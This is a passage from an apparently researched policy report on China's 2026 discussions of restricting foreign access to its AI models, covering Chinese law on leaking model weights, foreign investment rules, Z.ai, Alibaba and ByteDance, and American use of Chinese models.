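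Some Chinese scholars had already argued for graded regulation, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of a model AI law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. That draft was an expert proposal, not a government bill. In a 2026 paper that Cheung and Wang cite, Huang Li proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Huang would sort models by the harm they could help cause rather than by how advanced they are. Developers would then have something specific to test for, though a court or regulator would still have to decide how much help is too much.

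At a conference in Wuzhen in November, Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen language models, argued against a suggestion to grade models by restricting access to strong ones, leaving weak ones unrestricted and putting conditions on those in between. Jia reported Liu as saying that people may be underestimating what current models can do, and that in a few years better post-training (training done after a model's main training) could unlock abilities in models that are already public. A model in the lowest tier might then belong in the highest, and it would be too late to withdraw it. Liu was not responding to Chen's proposal, but the objection applies to it. Liu preferred to look for solutions outside the model, such as laws and industry norms.

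Alibaba has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions on its releases. Liu did accept that open models carry extra risks, because developers cannot repair them remotely after release and other people can remove their safeguards. The objection is a good one against any scheme that grades a model only once, before release. It could also support stricter rules than Chen's, since a regulator who cannot tell what a model will be able to do later might hold back more of them.

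### How other outlets changed the story

Several outlets repeating the July report made Beijing's position sound firmer than Reuters had. PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* described the idea as a "ban", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published two days later, described both America and China as considering "blocking access to their best AI". Reuters' sources had talked about limits, which could also mean a licence or review that allows some foreigners access.

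The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* called the discussions "plans" and suggested Beijing might pull China's open models "back in". No government can recall models that people have already downloaded, and two of the sources had said the limits might cover only future models.

*China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), an item in Fortune's technology newsletter, referred to the government's "proposal", although Reuters had not reported that one existed. The item also mistakenly listed "X.ai" among the Chinese companies at the meetings, where Reuters had named Z.ai. Readers could therefore think that xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, had been negotiating with Beijing.

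Later reports also made the claims about leaks and funding sound more certain. ChinaTechNews wrote that Chinese officials "are considering" both, without saying that only one person had mentioned them, though it kept the warnings that the measures might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Cheung and Wang repeated the leak idea in August, again without noting that it had a single source.

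Even The Straits Times, which carried the full story, ran an AI-generated summary above it with the claim that concerns about models like Mythos "have heightened China's efforts to safeguard domestic AI". The story itself does not link those concerns to China's efforts.

PYMNTS dates the Reuters story to Tuesday 7 July and ChinaTechNews to Wednesday, probably because of time zones. The Straits Times published it at 7:35 on Wednesday morning in Singapore, when it was still Tuesday evening in New York.

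Confusing the roundtable with government policy is more serious, and it happens even in careful work. Cheung and Wang open their analysis by claiming that "Beijing is converging on" a tiered approach that would restrict the most sensitive models to domestic use. They cite the roundtable, several academic papers and a late-July explanation of the same logic by the CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian, which does suggest some official sympathy for the idea. But in their conclusion they describe it as still a conversation among legal scholars and in the Party's mouthpiece, which has not made its way into legislation. This description fits their evidence better than the opening claim does. It is also closer to the view of Webster, who wrote four days later that the government "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance" between open models and control.

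## What the leak offence and the funding limits would add to Chinese law

A person told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that the leak offence would cover "any leak or theft" of proprietary AI technology. Chinese courts can already imprison someone for five years or more for giving a company's technology to foreigners, so a new offence would add most in other cases, such as theft by a Chinese competitor or a careless leak. The same person also described limits on who may fund AI start-ups. The existing security review mainly covers foreign investors who gain influence over a company, and a new rule could extend to foreigners who buy small stakes.

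### A security law without penalties

"National security law" most obviously refers to the National Security Law of 2015. In the translation on Stanford University's DigiChina site, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), most of the law's 84 articles give tasks to the state. Article 24 commits the state to protecting intellectual property and scientific secrets, and Article 59 provides for security reviews of foreign investment and key technologies. Article 77 requires citizens and companies to keep confidential any state secrets they know, report acts that harm national security and help the security agencies.

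None of the 2015 law's articles sets a prison term or a fine. People who harm national security are liable "according to the law", which in practice means a different law. Reuters' source may have been referring loosely to China's security laws as a group. If officials meant the 2015 law, they would still need to set the penalty in another law, most likely the Criminal Law. The commerce ministry can't do that, because only the national legislature can create crimes.

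### An engineer takes unreleased weights abroad

Suppose an engineer at a Beijing AI company copies the weights of an unreleased model to a private drive, flies to Singapore and gives them to a new employer. The engineer's sentence would depend largely on whether a court considered the weights a trade secret, intelligence or a state secret.

The legislature's English translation, China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), lists giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners as a national security crime (Article 111) and giving them trade secrets as an intellectual property crime (Article 219-1). Two judicial interpretations, from 2001 and 2025, explain how courts should apply these articles.

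| The weights count as | What prosecutors would need to show | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| A trade secret (Article 219-1) | The company protected the weights, and the engineer illegally gave them to a foreign party | Up to 5 years, or only a fine; at least 5 years if the loss or gain exceeds 300,000 yuan |
| Intelligence (Article 111) | The weights concern national security or interests and are not public | Normally up to 5 years; 5 to 10 for serious harm to national security; 10 to life for especially serious harm |
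| A state secret (Article 111) | The weights are classified, or the engineer knew or should have known that they concerned national security | Depends mainly on the level: up to 5 years, 5 to 10, or 10 to life |

In the very worst cases under Article 111, courts can also impose the death penalty.

**Trade secrets** are the easiest category to apply. *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), the market regulator's rules on trade secrets, took effect on 1 June, just before the talks. The rules define a trade secret as information that isn't generally known, has commercial value and is reasonably protected by its owner. They list data, algorithms and code as examples. They don't mention model weights, but expensive weights kept behind access controls would seem to meet the definition.

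The engineer would break these rules before reaching the airport by downloading the file without permission to a device the company doesn't control. The Singapore employer would break them too if it knew, or should have known, where the weights came from. The regulator can fine an infringer up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, such as those that harm the national interest.

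Article 219-1, which China Daily prints as Article 219a, covers prison sentences. The foreign recipient can be anyone, including a private company. The National Law Review contrasts this with the American Economic Espionage Act, under which the theft must benefit a foreign government or its agent.

The 300,000-yuan line is only about US$41,000, according to China Daily's *SPC and SPP issue judicial interpretation clarifying criminal threshold* (2025). The full text of the interpretation, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court and Supreme People’s Procuratorate Issue Interpretation* (2025), includes methods for valuing the loss:

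- If someone steals a secret but nobody has used or disclosed it, a court can use a reasonable licence fee.
- If the thief or a new employer uses it, the court can use the owner's lost profits.
- If the secret becomes public, the court can use its commercial value, including what it cost to develop.

A frontier model would almost certainly pass 300,000 yuan by any of these methods, so the engineer would probably face at least five years in prison, and prosecutors would not have to prove any harm to national security. (The translation's clause on foreign recipients cites Article 219 but describes the conduct in Article 219-1.)

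The legal definition of "intelligence" in China covers much more than spying. The 2001 *Interpretations of Certain Issues Regarding the Specific Laws to be Used* defines it as matters that concern national security and interests and are not yet public, or should not be public under the relevant rules. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, provides a partial translation with the Chinese original. An unreleased model that can find software flaws could easily fit this definition. A model for writing advertisements would be harder to fit, though prosecutors could try because "interests" is vague.

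The engineer might get a shorter sentence if prosecutors chose the intelligence charge. Under the 2001 interpretation, giving intelligence to foreigners is a relatively minor case, with a maximum sentence of five years, unless it seriously harms national security or interests. A serious trade-secret case carries a minimum of five years. Prosecutors seeking a longer sentence on the intelligence charge would have to show that harm, which could be difficult if the Singapore company only used the model to improve its own chatbot.

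The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers science and technology secrets as well as military and diplomatic ones. LexisNexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) translates the definition of state secrets as matters that have a vital bearing on national security and interests, "as identified by ...", and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Secrets are classified as confidential, secret or top secret. The national secrecy administration decides what each level covers, alone or with other central bodies.

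A private company's model doesn't become a state secret just because it is valuable or the company marks the file "secret". It is also unlikely to be a "work secret", a looser category of sensitive official information. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, that category applies mainly to government agencies and related bodies.

But the engineer can't assume that unmarked weights are safe to share. Under the 2001 interpretation, a court can convict someone of supplying state secrets if the person knew, or should have known, that an unmarked item concerned national security. Courts ask the national or provincial secrecy department when they need to determine whether something is a state secret and at which level, so the engineer might learn the official status of the weights only after an arrest.

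The prison sentence also depends on the number of items. One item at the "secret" level normally carries five to ten years, and three or more carry at least ten. The interpretation has no rule for how to count a model, so an engineer who took the weights, the training code and the notes on training data might have taken one item or three.

The state can also use the Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023. It defines espionage to include illegally providing a foreign organisation with state secrets, intelligence or "other" documents, data and items that concern national security and interests. The foreign organisation doesn't have to be a spy agency. Mondaq lists the protection of all such documents and data among the revision's main changes.

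The added words go beyond Article 111, which covers only state secrets and intelligence. If the engineer's conduct falls short of a crime, state security officers can issue a warning, impose a fine or detain the engineer for up to 15 days. A longer sentence is possible only under the Criminal Law.

If the engineer took no files, the case would be much weaker. The trade-secret rules usually let former employees use general knowledge, skills and industry experience from their old job. But a particular recipe for training data can be a trade secret, and so can the results of failed experiments, which would save a competitor from repeating them. The rules don't specify how to separate a remembered recipe from general experience.

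### When the developer publishes its own weights

When Z.ai posts a model for anyone to download, foreigners get the same file as in the engineer's case, but with the owner's permission, so there is no theft. Publication also ends the model's status as a trade secret, because the rules exclude information that people in the field can get from public sources. Z.ai can still keep its unpublished training data and methods secret.

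If the weights are a state secret, the company's permission to publish them may not be enough, because the decision isn't the company's to make. A developer that published classified weights could itself be the leaker. Disclosing state secrets is an offence under Article 398 of the Criminal Law, separate from the offence in Article 111, and Article 398 can apply to serious cases of posting them online.

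A leak offence could therefore be used to enforce limits on open-weight releases. Reuters' source described the leak or theft of proprietary technology, which sounds more like something an employee or a hacker would do than a company publishing its own work. But if officials adopted both ideas from the talks, they would have to decide whether a company that published a restricted model had broken an export rule or committed a national security crime.

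### What a new leak offence could change

The biggest change might be for leaks within China. If the engineer had taken the weights to a competitor in Shenzhen instead of Singapore, neither Article 111 nor Article 219-1 would normally apply. The ordinary trade-secret offence, Article 219, carries up to three years in prison, or three to ten years if the loss or gain is more than ten times the 300,000-yuan threshold. If "any leak or theft" is read literally, the leak offence would make this dispute between two Chinese companies a national security case, even though the technology never left the country.

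A broad offence could also cover careless leaks. An employee who accidentally leaves model weights on an open server hasn't stolen or deliberately disclosed a trade secret. Article 398 already covers negligent leaks of state secrets, and lawmakers could do the same for important AI technology. Companies would then have a strong reason to restrict access to weights even among their own researchers.

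It is less clear what "theft" would mean for a model that outsiders use through an API. A competitor can send the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a method called distillation, without any weights leaving the developer's servers. The trade-secret rules generally allow people to take apart and analyse a product they got through a public channel, but it isn't obvious that the rules were written with distillation in mind.

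A security offence would also give the company less say in the outcome. In a trade-secret case, the court may give a lighter sentence if the company forgives the defendant. If the state is the victim, a settlement between the defendant and the company should matter less.

Officials could make existing penalties easier to apply without creating a new crime. The secrecy administration could add certain AI technology to the scope of state secrets, or the Supreme People's Court could issue an interpretation explaining when model weights count as intelligence. Neither step would go as far as the change Reuters' source described, which would make every theft of AI technology a national security offence.

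### How foreign money reaches Chinese AI start-ups

Many Chinese start-ups raise dollars through a holding company outside China, often in the Cayman Islands. A venture fund collects money from investors such as American pension funds and university endowments, then buys shares in the holding company, which passes the money to the business in China. Where Chinese law doesn't let foreigners own the business, the holding company can control it through contracts instead. The fund hopes to make a profit when the start-up lists on a stock exchange or someone buys it.

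Hong Kong is a popular place to list. A start-up can list either its offshore holding company there (a red-chip listing) or the Chinese company itself (by issuing H-shares). China's securities regulator has been pushing companies towards H-shares, according to *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), a note by the international law firm Withers. In March 2026 the regulator confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle their offshore structures before listing.

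Only one red-chip company reportedly got clearance for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2026, down from about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. This pressure affects where a company is incorporated more than who owns it, because foreigners can also buy H-shares.

A separate security review applies to the investment itself. The NDRC and the commerce ministry created the current review rules in December 2020. According to Withers, the rules have two tiers. Investors in military and defence-related businesses must file before completing a deal, whether or not they will gain control. Investors in the second tier, which includes key technologies and important internet products, must file only if they will own more than half of the company or have significant influence over its decisions, staff, finances or technology.

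The review office has 15 working days to decide whether to open a review, 30 for a general review and 60, which it can extend, for a special one. Until recently, many investors didn't bother to file. The rules set no specific penalty for not filing, and the office's strongest power is to order the parties to undo the deal.

This test can miss investments like Benchmark's in Manus. At a valuation of around US$500 million, the whole US$75 million round bought roughly 15% of the company at most, and Benchmark's share was smaller because Chinese investors also took part. Meta's purchase of the whole company would clearly need a filing, but an investment like Benchmark's would not unless it also gave Benchmark significant influence over the company.

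The American government also restricts this money. Since January 2025, its outbound investment rule has banned Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI and required them to report others to the Treasury.

### The April guidance on American capital

On 24 April, three days before the NDRC blocked the Manus sale, Bloomberg disclosed the instructions that Moonshot AI and StepFun had received. Agencies including the NDRC had told several firms in the preceding weeks to reject money from the US unless officials explicitly approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Moonshot AI was considering a stock market listing at the time.

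The instruction to ByteDance was slightly different. Officials told it not to allow secondary share sales to American investors without clearance, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard's *China to curb US investment in tech companies Bloomberg News reports*. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder sells shares to a new one and the company gets no money, so the instruction must have been about who owns ByteDance, not how it pays for its models.

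The sources were again unnamed. According to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and no Chinese official had confirmed it. On 22 May an NDRC spokesperson responded that China had never barred technology companies from accepting foreign investment, according to MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026).

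The spokesperson's statement and Bloomberg's report can both be true, although the headline presents the statement as a denial. A company that needs permission to take American money isn't barred from taking it. Most likely, some companies had received private instructions that the NDRC didn't want to describe as a policy.

### A ban, an approval or a cap on control

"Who can fund" could mean three different rules. Suppose an American fund offers a Chinese start-up US$50 million for 8% of its shares and a board seat.

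Under a ban on American investors, the start-up would have to refuse. Officials would also need to define an American investor. A fund in Singapore may manage money from a Californian pension scheme, which Bloomberg's phrase "capital of US origin" would seem to include. Enforcing that would require start-ups to ask each fund where its money came from. A ban would be even harder to apply to a company like Z.ai, whose shares trade in Hong Kong every day.

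If the rule required prior approval, the fund could invest once officials agreed. Officials could reject some investors, accept others and attach conditions, without publishing a list of unwelcome countries. The drawback is delay, because a start-up with three months of money left may not be able to wait for a special review of 60 working days.

Under a cap on control, the fund could buy its 8% but might have to give up the board seat, any veto over major decisions and access to technical information. Such a cap would also suit listed companies, because small public shareholders have almost no influence.

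Prior approval seems the most likely, since it matches the April guidance and could use the existing review. The NDRC and the commerce ministry, which were both at the talks, could move AI into the tier where investors must file even if they won't gain control. They issued the current rules together, so they could probably make this change themselves, but they could not create the leak offence that way.

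### Is the money worth the risk?

Supporters of limits can argue that an investor gets more than a share of the profits. Venture investors often receive board seats and regular reports on a company's plans, and they may press the founders to sell to the highest bidder. That bidder may be an American competitor, as with Manus, and an order to undo the deal may come too late. Even if officials make the parties return shares and money, the engineers' new colleagues will still know what the engineers have explained to them. Checking the first investment would let officials act before any of this happens.

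The Manus case supports this argument less than it seems to. The company moved to Singapore after Benchmark invested, but Withers reports that the restructuring came shortly after criticism of American investment in a Chinese competitor. That political pressure may have influenced the move more than any request from Benchmark. A fund with an 8% stake and no board seat is also unlikely to learn how a model works, let alone take its weights. The risk comes mostly from investors' influence and access to information, which is a reason to prefer a cap on foreign investment to a ban.

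The main drawback of limiting foreign funding would be less money for companies that need a lot of it. Training and running frontier models takes large amounts of computing power, which start-ups have to pay for long before they make a profit. Alibaba and ByteDance can use income from their other businesses, but Moonshot AI and StepFun have no such businesses, so the limits could leave them further behind. Chinese investors and state funds could replace some of the money, but if fewer bidders compete for shares, founders will probably have to accept worse terms.

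Uncertainty can reduce investment even without a ban. The American law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *The Manus Decision* (2026) that the order had significant implications for US venture funds, among other investors. A fund now has to consider that Beijing may reverse the sale it expected to profit from. The American rule already keeps some of this money out, so a Chinese limit may cause less additional loss than it would have a few years ago. For the same reason, Beijing has less American influence left to remove.

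Funding limits could also encourage the departures that officials want to prevent. A founder who expects trouble raising dollars in Beijing may start the company in Singapore instead, before it has any valuable technology for China's export rules to cover.

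## The companies at the talks, their models and their foreign users in July 2026

Of the three companies Reuters named, Z.ai probably had the most to lose from limits on foreign access. It let anyone download its best model, and most of its revenue came from an online platform with users in many countries. Alibaba and ByteDance mostly kept their strongest models closed, and both had much larger businesses to fall back on.

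### GLM-5.2 against the leading American models

Z.ai is a Beijing company founded in 2019 and formerly called Zhipu AI. In mid-June, at about the time the talks began, it released GLM-5.2, a text model designed mainly for programming and other long tasks. The company put the weights on the download sites Hugging Face and ModelScope, according to its project page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, and also sold access through its own API. The licence lets anyone use, change and resell the model. In *GLM-5.2-FP8*, a description for people running the model themselves, Z.ai advertised "no regional limits, technical access without borders", while the commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access.

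The GLM-5.2 file is 1.51 terabytes, according to Willison, a software developer who reviews new models on a blog. Z.ai also published a compressed version about half as big, which fits on one server with eight data-centre chips, but such a server is too expensive for most individuals and small companies. They can instead rent access from a company that has already downloaded the weights. In June at least eight companies besides Z.ai offered this, including Fireworks, Baseten and Nebius, according to *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), a report by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The American chipmaker Nvidia offered a trial service worldwide, according to its *GLM-5.2*. An American customer of Nvidia or Fireworks can therefore use GLM-5.2 without dealing with Z.ai.

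Z.ai compared GLM-5.2 with three American models on about 20 tests. These are some of its results, and higher scores are better:

| Test | Type of task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing problems in existing software | 62.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Doing jobs by typing computer commands | 81.0 | 85 | 84 | 74 |
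| DeepSWE | Longer software engineering tasks | 46.2 | 58 | 70 | 10 |
| NL2Repo | Building a whole project from a description | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 | 33.4 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long software tasks | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | Using other programs as tools | 76.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 69.2 |
| CritPt | Research problems in physics | 20.9 | 20.9 | 27.1 | 17.7 |

GLM-5.2 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on all seven benchmarks. It narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three but lost badly on DeepSWE. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 matched or beat GLM-5.2 on every benchmark. Claude led by one point on MCP-Atlas and by almost 21 on NL2Repo. A company would therefore notice less difference when using the models to fix bugs than when using them to build a program from scratch.

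Z.ai ran most of the tests of GLM-5.2 itself, but the independent results are similar. Artificial Analysis measured the model at 78% on Terminal-Bench and 21% on CritPt. On GDPval-AA, the firm's test of practical work tasks, GLM-5.2 effectively tied with GPT-5.5, scoring 1524 to GPT-5.5's 1514. On the firm's overall index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, and the next-best open-weight models, from MiniMax and DeepSeek, scored 44.

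GLM-5.2 still trailed the best American model. Z.ai's comparison left out Anthropic's Fable 5. Quartz (2026), summarizing a CNBC story, reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, put Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. But in mid-June the American order was keeping Fable 5 off the market, so Z.ai's table covered the models that customers could choose between.

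GLM-5.2 was also much cheaper than GPT-5.5. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. According to Dataconomy, Z.ai charged US$1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, roughly one-sixth of GPT-5.5's price.

Officials worried about Mythos had another reason to be interested in GLM-5.2. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the company worked with several security teams on continuing tests after the model's launch. By the end of June, they had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browsers. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. Reuters did not report that anyone raised these findings at the talks.

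### What Z.ai earned from its platform

Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan (about US$142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. Its open platform and API brought in 86.5% of that, up from 15.2%. Most of the rest came from installing models on customers' own computers, the company's main business until the end of 2025. Z.ai still lost 2.07 billion yuan in the half-year and spent more than twice its revenue on research and development.

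The platform had 5.8 million business and developer users at the end of June. Z.ai's business reached 218 countries and regions by early 2026, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it published under its former listed name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. More than 242,000 developers were paying for its programming subscription. Dolphin Research, in a summary of the results for investors, says these developers were in 196 countries.

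These numbers show how widely Z.ai had spread but not how much foreigners paid, since a country with one paying developer counts as much as a country with 50,000. The platform's 825 million yuan in revenue includes sales to Chinese customers, so it is only an upper limit on what Z.ai would have lost in that half-year if the government had cut off foreign API users. Z.ai was already losing so much money that losing even a small part of this revenue would have mattered.

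Z.ai also makes closed models. Willison notes that GLM-5V-Turbo, which can work with images, is one of them. In March 2026 Z.ai began exploring deals to offer closed models on foreign companies' computing platforms and share the revenue from each request, according to Dolphin Research. If the foreign companies ran the models on their own servers, Z.ai would have to give them the weights, so even a rule that banned the transfer of closed weights but not API access would put the plan at risk.

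### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were two of the most widely used AI models in China, according to The Straits Times. Foreign use of their models mattered less to these companies than to Z.ai, because Alibaba also had shopping sites and a cloud business, and ByteDance had video apps.

Alibaba offered the best version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. By June it had a newer model, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 60.6 on SWE-bench Pro in Z.ai's comparison, just behind GLM-5.2. Qwen3.7-Max was presumably closed too, because Alibaba had not released the weights of earlier Max models and Artificial Analysis named no Qwen model among the four leading open-weight models in June.

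Foreigners could download the weaker Qwen models but depended on Alibaba's servers for the strongest. Some of those servers are outside China, since Alibaba's cloud business has data centres in Singapore and elsewhere. The number of Qwen downloads is a poor measure of Alibaba's foreign income because downloads are free. Alibaba earns money when users pay for its API or rent its computers to run the models.

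ByteDance was the least open of the three. Its Seed research team develops the models behind Doubao, and the main ones are closed. Foreign businesses can buy access through BytePlus, ByteDance's overseas cloud service. The team has also published some smaller models, such as Seed-OSS, released in August 2025 with 36 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GLM-5.2.

ByteDance is privately owned and doesn't have to publish its accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it earns from foreign AI customers. It also has hundreds of millions of foreign users on TikTok and the video editor CapCut. If those apps use a restricted model, officials would have to decide whether using the apps abroad counts as access to the model.

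### How the same restriction would affect each company

A ban on releasing weights would change Z.ai's business the most. Other companies could no longer offer its newest model, and developers could no longer try it on their own machines. Z.ai says in its *Interim Results Announcement* that it needs the wide distribution that comes from open release to get feedback from real work.

Z.ai could also gain, because foreigners who wanted its next model would have to pay Z.ai instead of Fireworks or Baseten. But many American developers would probably refuse, because they worry about the security of their data and the company's ties to Beijing. According to Quartz, businesses can avoid sending data to Z.ai by running the model themselves or going through an intermediary, but both options require someone other than Z.ai to have the weights. The US Commerce Department also put Z.ai on its trade blacklist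 in 2025, which doesn't stop Americans from using the company's models but makes cautious legal departments less likely to approve a contract.

A ban limited to the most advanced weights would change little for Alibaba, which already held back its strongest models, and even less for ByteDance. But both could lose a little as users of Z.ai's models. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, ByteDance and Alibaba had each integrated Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model, within 24 hours of its release. If Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, they would need an agreement with Z.ai, a competitor, to get its next model.

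**A ban on foreign API access** would hurt Z.ai most relative to its size, because it would lose its foreign platform revenue. Most foreign users of its GLM-5.2 model, however, could move to another host within days and keep the same model. Foreign customers of the closed Qwen and Seed models would have to rebuild their products around a different model, test them again and perhaps pay more, unless Alibaba or ByteDance has given another host the weights.

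A rule that covered only future models would have little effect at first. Eugene Cheah, who runs a platform for open models, told NPR that many users are "perfectly fine" one step behind the frontier, and compared Chinese models to a Honda that does the job of a Ferrari. Michigan Public carried the interview in *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

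But that gap would grow. Z.ai released six versions of its main model in about 11 months, so foreign users who were content to be one version behind could be five or six behind after a year. Missing even one version can be a real loss, since GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The same rule would be awkward for an online service, because Alibaba and ByteDance can update a closed model without customers downloading anything. If foreigners could use only models from before a certain date, the companies would have to keep old versions running for them while Chinese customers moved to newer ones. The companies might decide this wasn't worth the expense. Officials would also have to decide whether an improved Doubao counted as a future model or an update to the existing one.

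### How much American companies used Chinese models

The best-known figures on foreign use come from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. A developer connects a program to OpenRouter once and can then send each request to any of hundreds of models. Switching from an American model to a Chinese one may only require changing the model's name in the program. OpenRouter counts the tokens that pass through it, so it can see which models its customers use each week.

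On 7 July, the day of the July report, CNBC published OpenRouter's figures on American companies' token use. Quartz reported that Chinese models' share of those tokens had exceeded 30% every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. The share averaged 11% over the previous 12 months and 4.5% in the first half of 2025.

Other reports based on OpenRouter data give higher numbers. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported a record of about 58% for American companies after a brief rise to 63% in the first week of July. Fortune (2026) also gives 58%, for mid-July. CNBC's data may have ended earlier, or the reports may have counted American companies differently. They all show the same steep rise, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

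OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and care about prices, so its traffic is not representative of American businesses as a whole. A company satisfied with one supplier has little reason to use a marketplace, and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or through their usual cloud provider. Among customers of Ramp, which handles spending for many American businesses, only 6.1% of those that spent money on AI in July were paying for platforms that host open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). That figure excludes businesses that ran the models themselves, but this alone cannot explain the gap between 6% and 46%.

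Counting tokens also makes cheap models look more important than counting money would. Justin Summerville, an analyst at OpenRouter, told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Chinese models had 46% of the tokens at that discount and top American models had the rest, the Chinese models would have received only about 8% to 25% of the money. Some models also use more tokens than others for the same job. GLM-5.2 needed 43,000 output tokens for an average task in Artificial Analysis' tests, while MiniMax-M3 needed 24,000.

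OpenRouter's figures underestimate the use of Chinese models in one way, because they leave out copies that companies run on their own servers. They measure how much American companies used models made in China, not how much traffic went to China, since a request for GLM-5.2 may go to an American host. Beijing could cut off only the requests that Chinese companies served themselves.

OpenRouter is small compared with the whole market. It handled about three trillion tokens a day when China alone was using 140 trillion, according to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter article from SUFE, a university in Shanghai. OpenRouter has grown quickly since, and the July report didn't drive its customers away. In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion OpenRouter tokens from users in all countries, or 53%, based on Yicai Global's *Chinese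 LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

### Popular companies that Reuters did not name

In mid-July the five most used models on OpenRouter came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, and all five were open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Fortune's top five for July included Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi instead of the Tencent and Z.ai models, probably because it covered a different week. Neither list included a ByteDance model.

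The companies that Reuters named at the talks were not the ones that American developers used most. Wallstreetcn described DeepSeek as the most popular choice among American companies in recent months. Reuters did not name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or MiniMax, though the ministry may have met them too. If officials had left them out, they would have had to consult them later or write a rule without hearing from some of the companies with the most foreign users. A limit on only the three named companies would have left foreigners with many other Chinese models.

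### What it would cost to switch to an American model

In June, the American start-up Lindy moved all the requests it had been sending to Anthropic's Claude over to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told CNBC that costs had fallen sharply and that the change would save millions of dollars within months. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also said it was switching to Chinese models to save money, according to Fortune (2026). Such companies would lose those savings if a restriction forced them back to American models.

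A company that sends GLM-5.2 one billion tokens a month and gets one billion back would pay Z.ai $1,400 for the input and $4,400 for the output, or $5,800 in total. If it had to use GPT-5.5 instead, the input alone would cost $5,000, at the July price of $5.00 per million tokens that Park reported in *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token usage*. If the whole bill is about six times as high, as Dataconomy's comparison suggests, the company would pay around $35,000 a month. That is about $29,000 more a month, or $350,000 more a year.

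The increase could be even steeper for a company using one of the cheapest models. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, so a billion would cost $140, compared with $5,000 for GPT-5.5. But few companies need GPT-5.5 for work that a small, fast model does well, so they would probably look for a cheaper American model first.

The difference in cost also depends on how many tokens each model uses. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work with half as many tokens, the company in the example would pay about $17,500 a month, or three times as much as before instead of six. Z.ai kept its price per token the same when it replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2, but the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis' tests rose from $0.25 to $0.46, mostly because the new model generated more text. Engineers would also have to adapt and test the company's software, which could cost a small company more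 than the first few months of higher bills.

However, the company could keep using GLM-5.2 through another host if Beijing closed Z.ai's API to foreigners, and competition between hosts should keep the price low. It would have to pay the higher American prices only if it needed a better model than the Chinese ones already published, or if it had relied on a closed model from Alibaba or ByteDance.

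The US government could do more to cut this company off from GLM-5.2 because it has authority over American hosts and their customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the administration could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*.

Chinese models may also become less of a bargain even without restrictions. Z.ai's average API price roughly doubled between the start of 2026 and late August, while use of its platform grew more than 40-fold. If limits on new Chinese models left foreign customers with fewer good alternatives, American companies would have less reason to cut prices. Even businesses that had never used a Chinese model could then pay more.

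## July to September 2026: further reports and the argument over restriction

On 21 July the Financial Times, citing two people involved in the discussions, reported that China's commerce ministry was asking AI and chip companies how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. Reuters had been unable to learn how any limits might work, but the Financial Times reported that the next revision of the export catalogue could provide a legal route. Regulators were still weighing the industry's comments, according to Reuters' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026).

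| Subject | Reuters, 7 July | Financial Times, 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Three people familiar with the talks | Two people involved in the talks |
| Companies | Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai | The same three (with Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu), plus chip companies |
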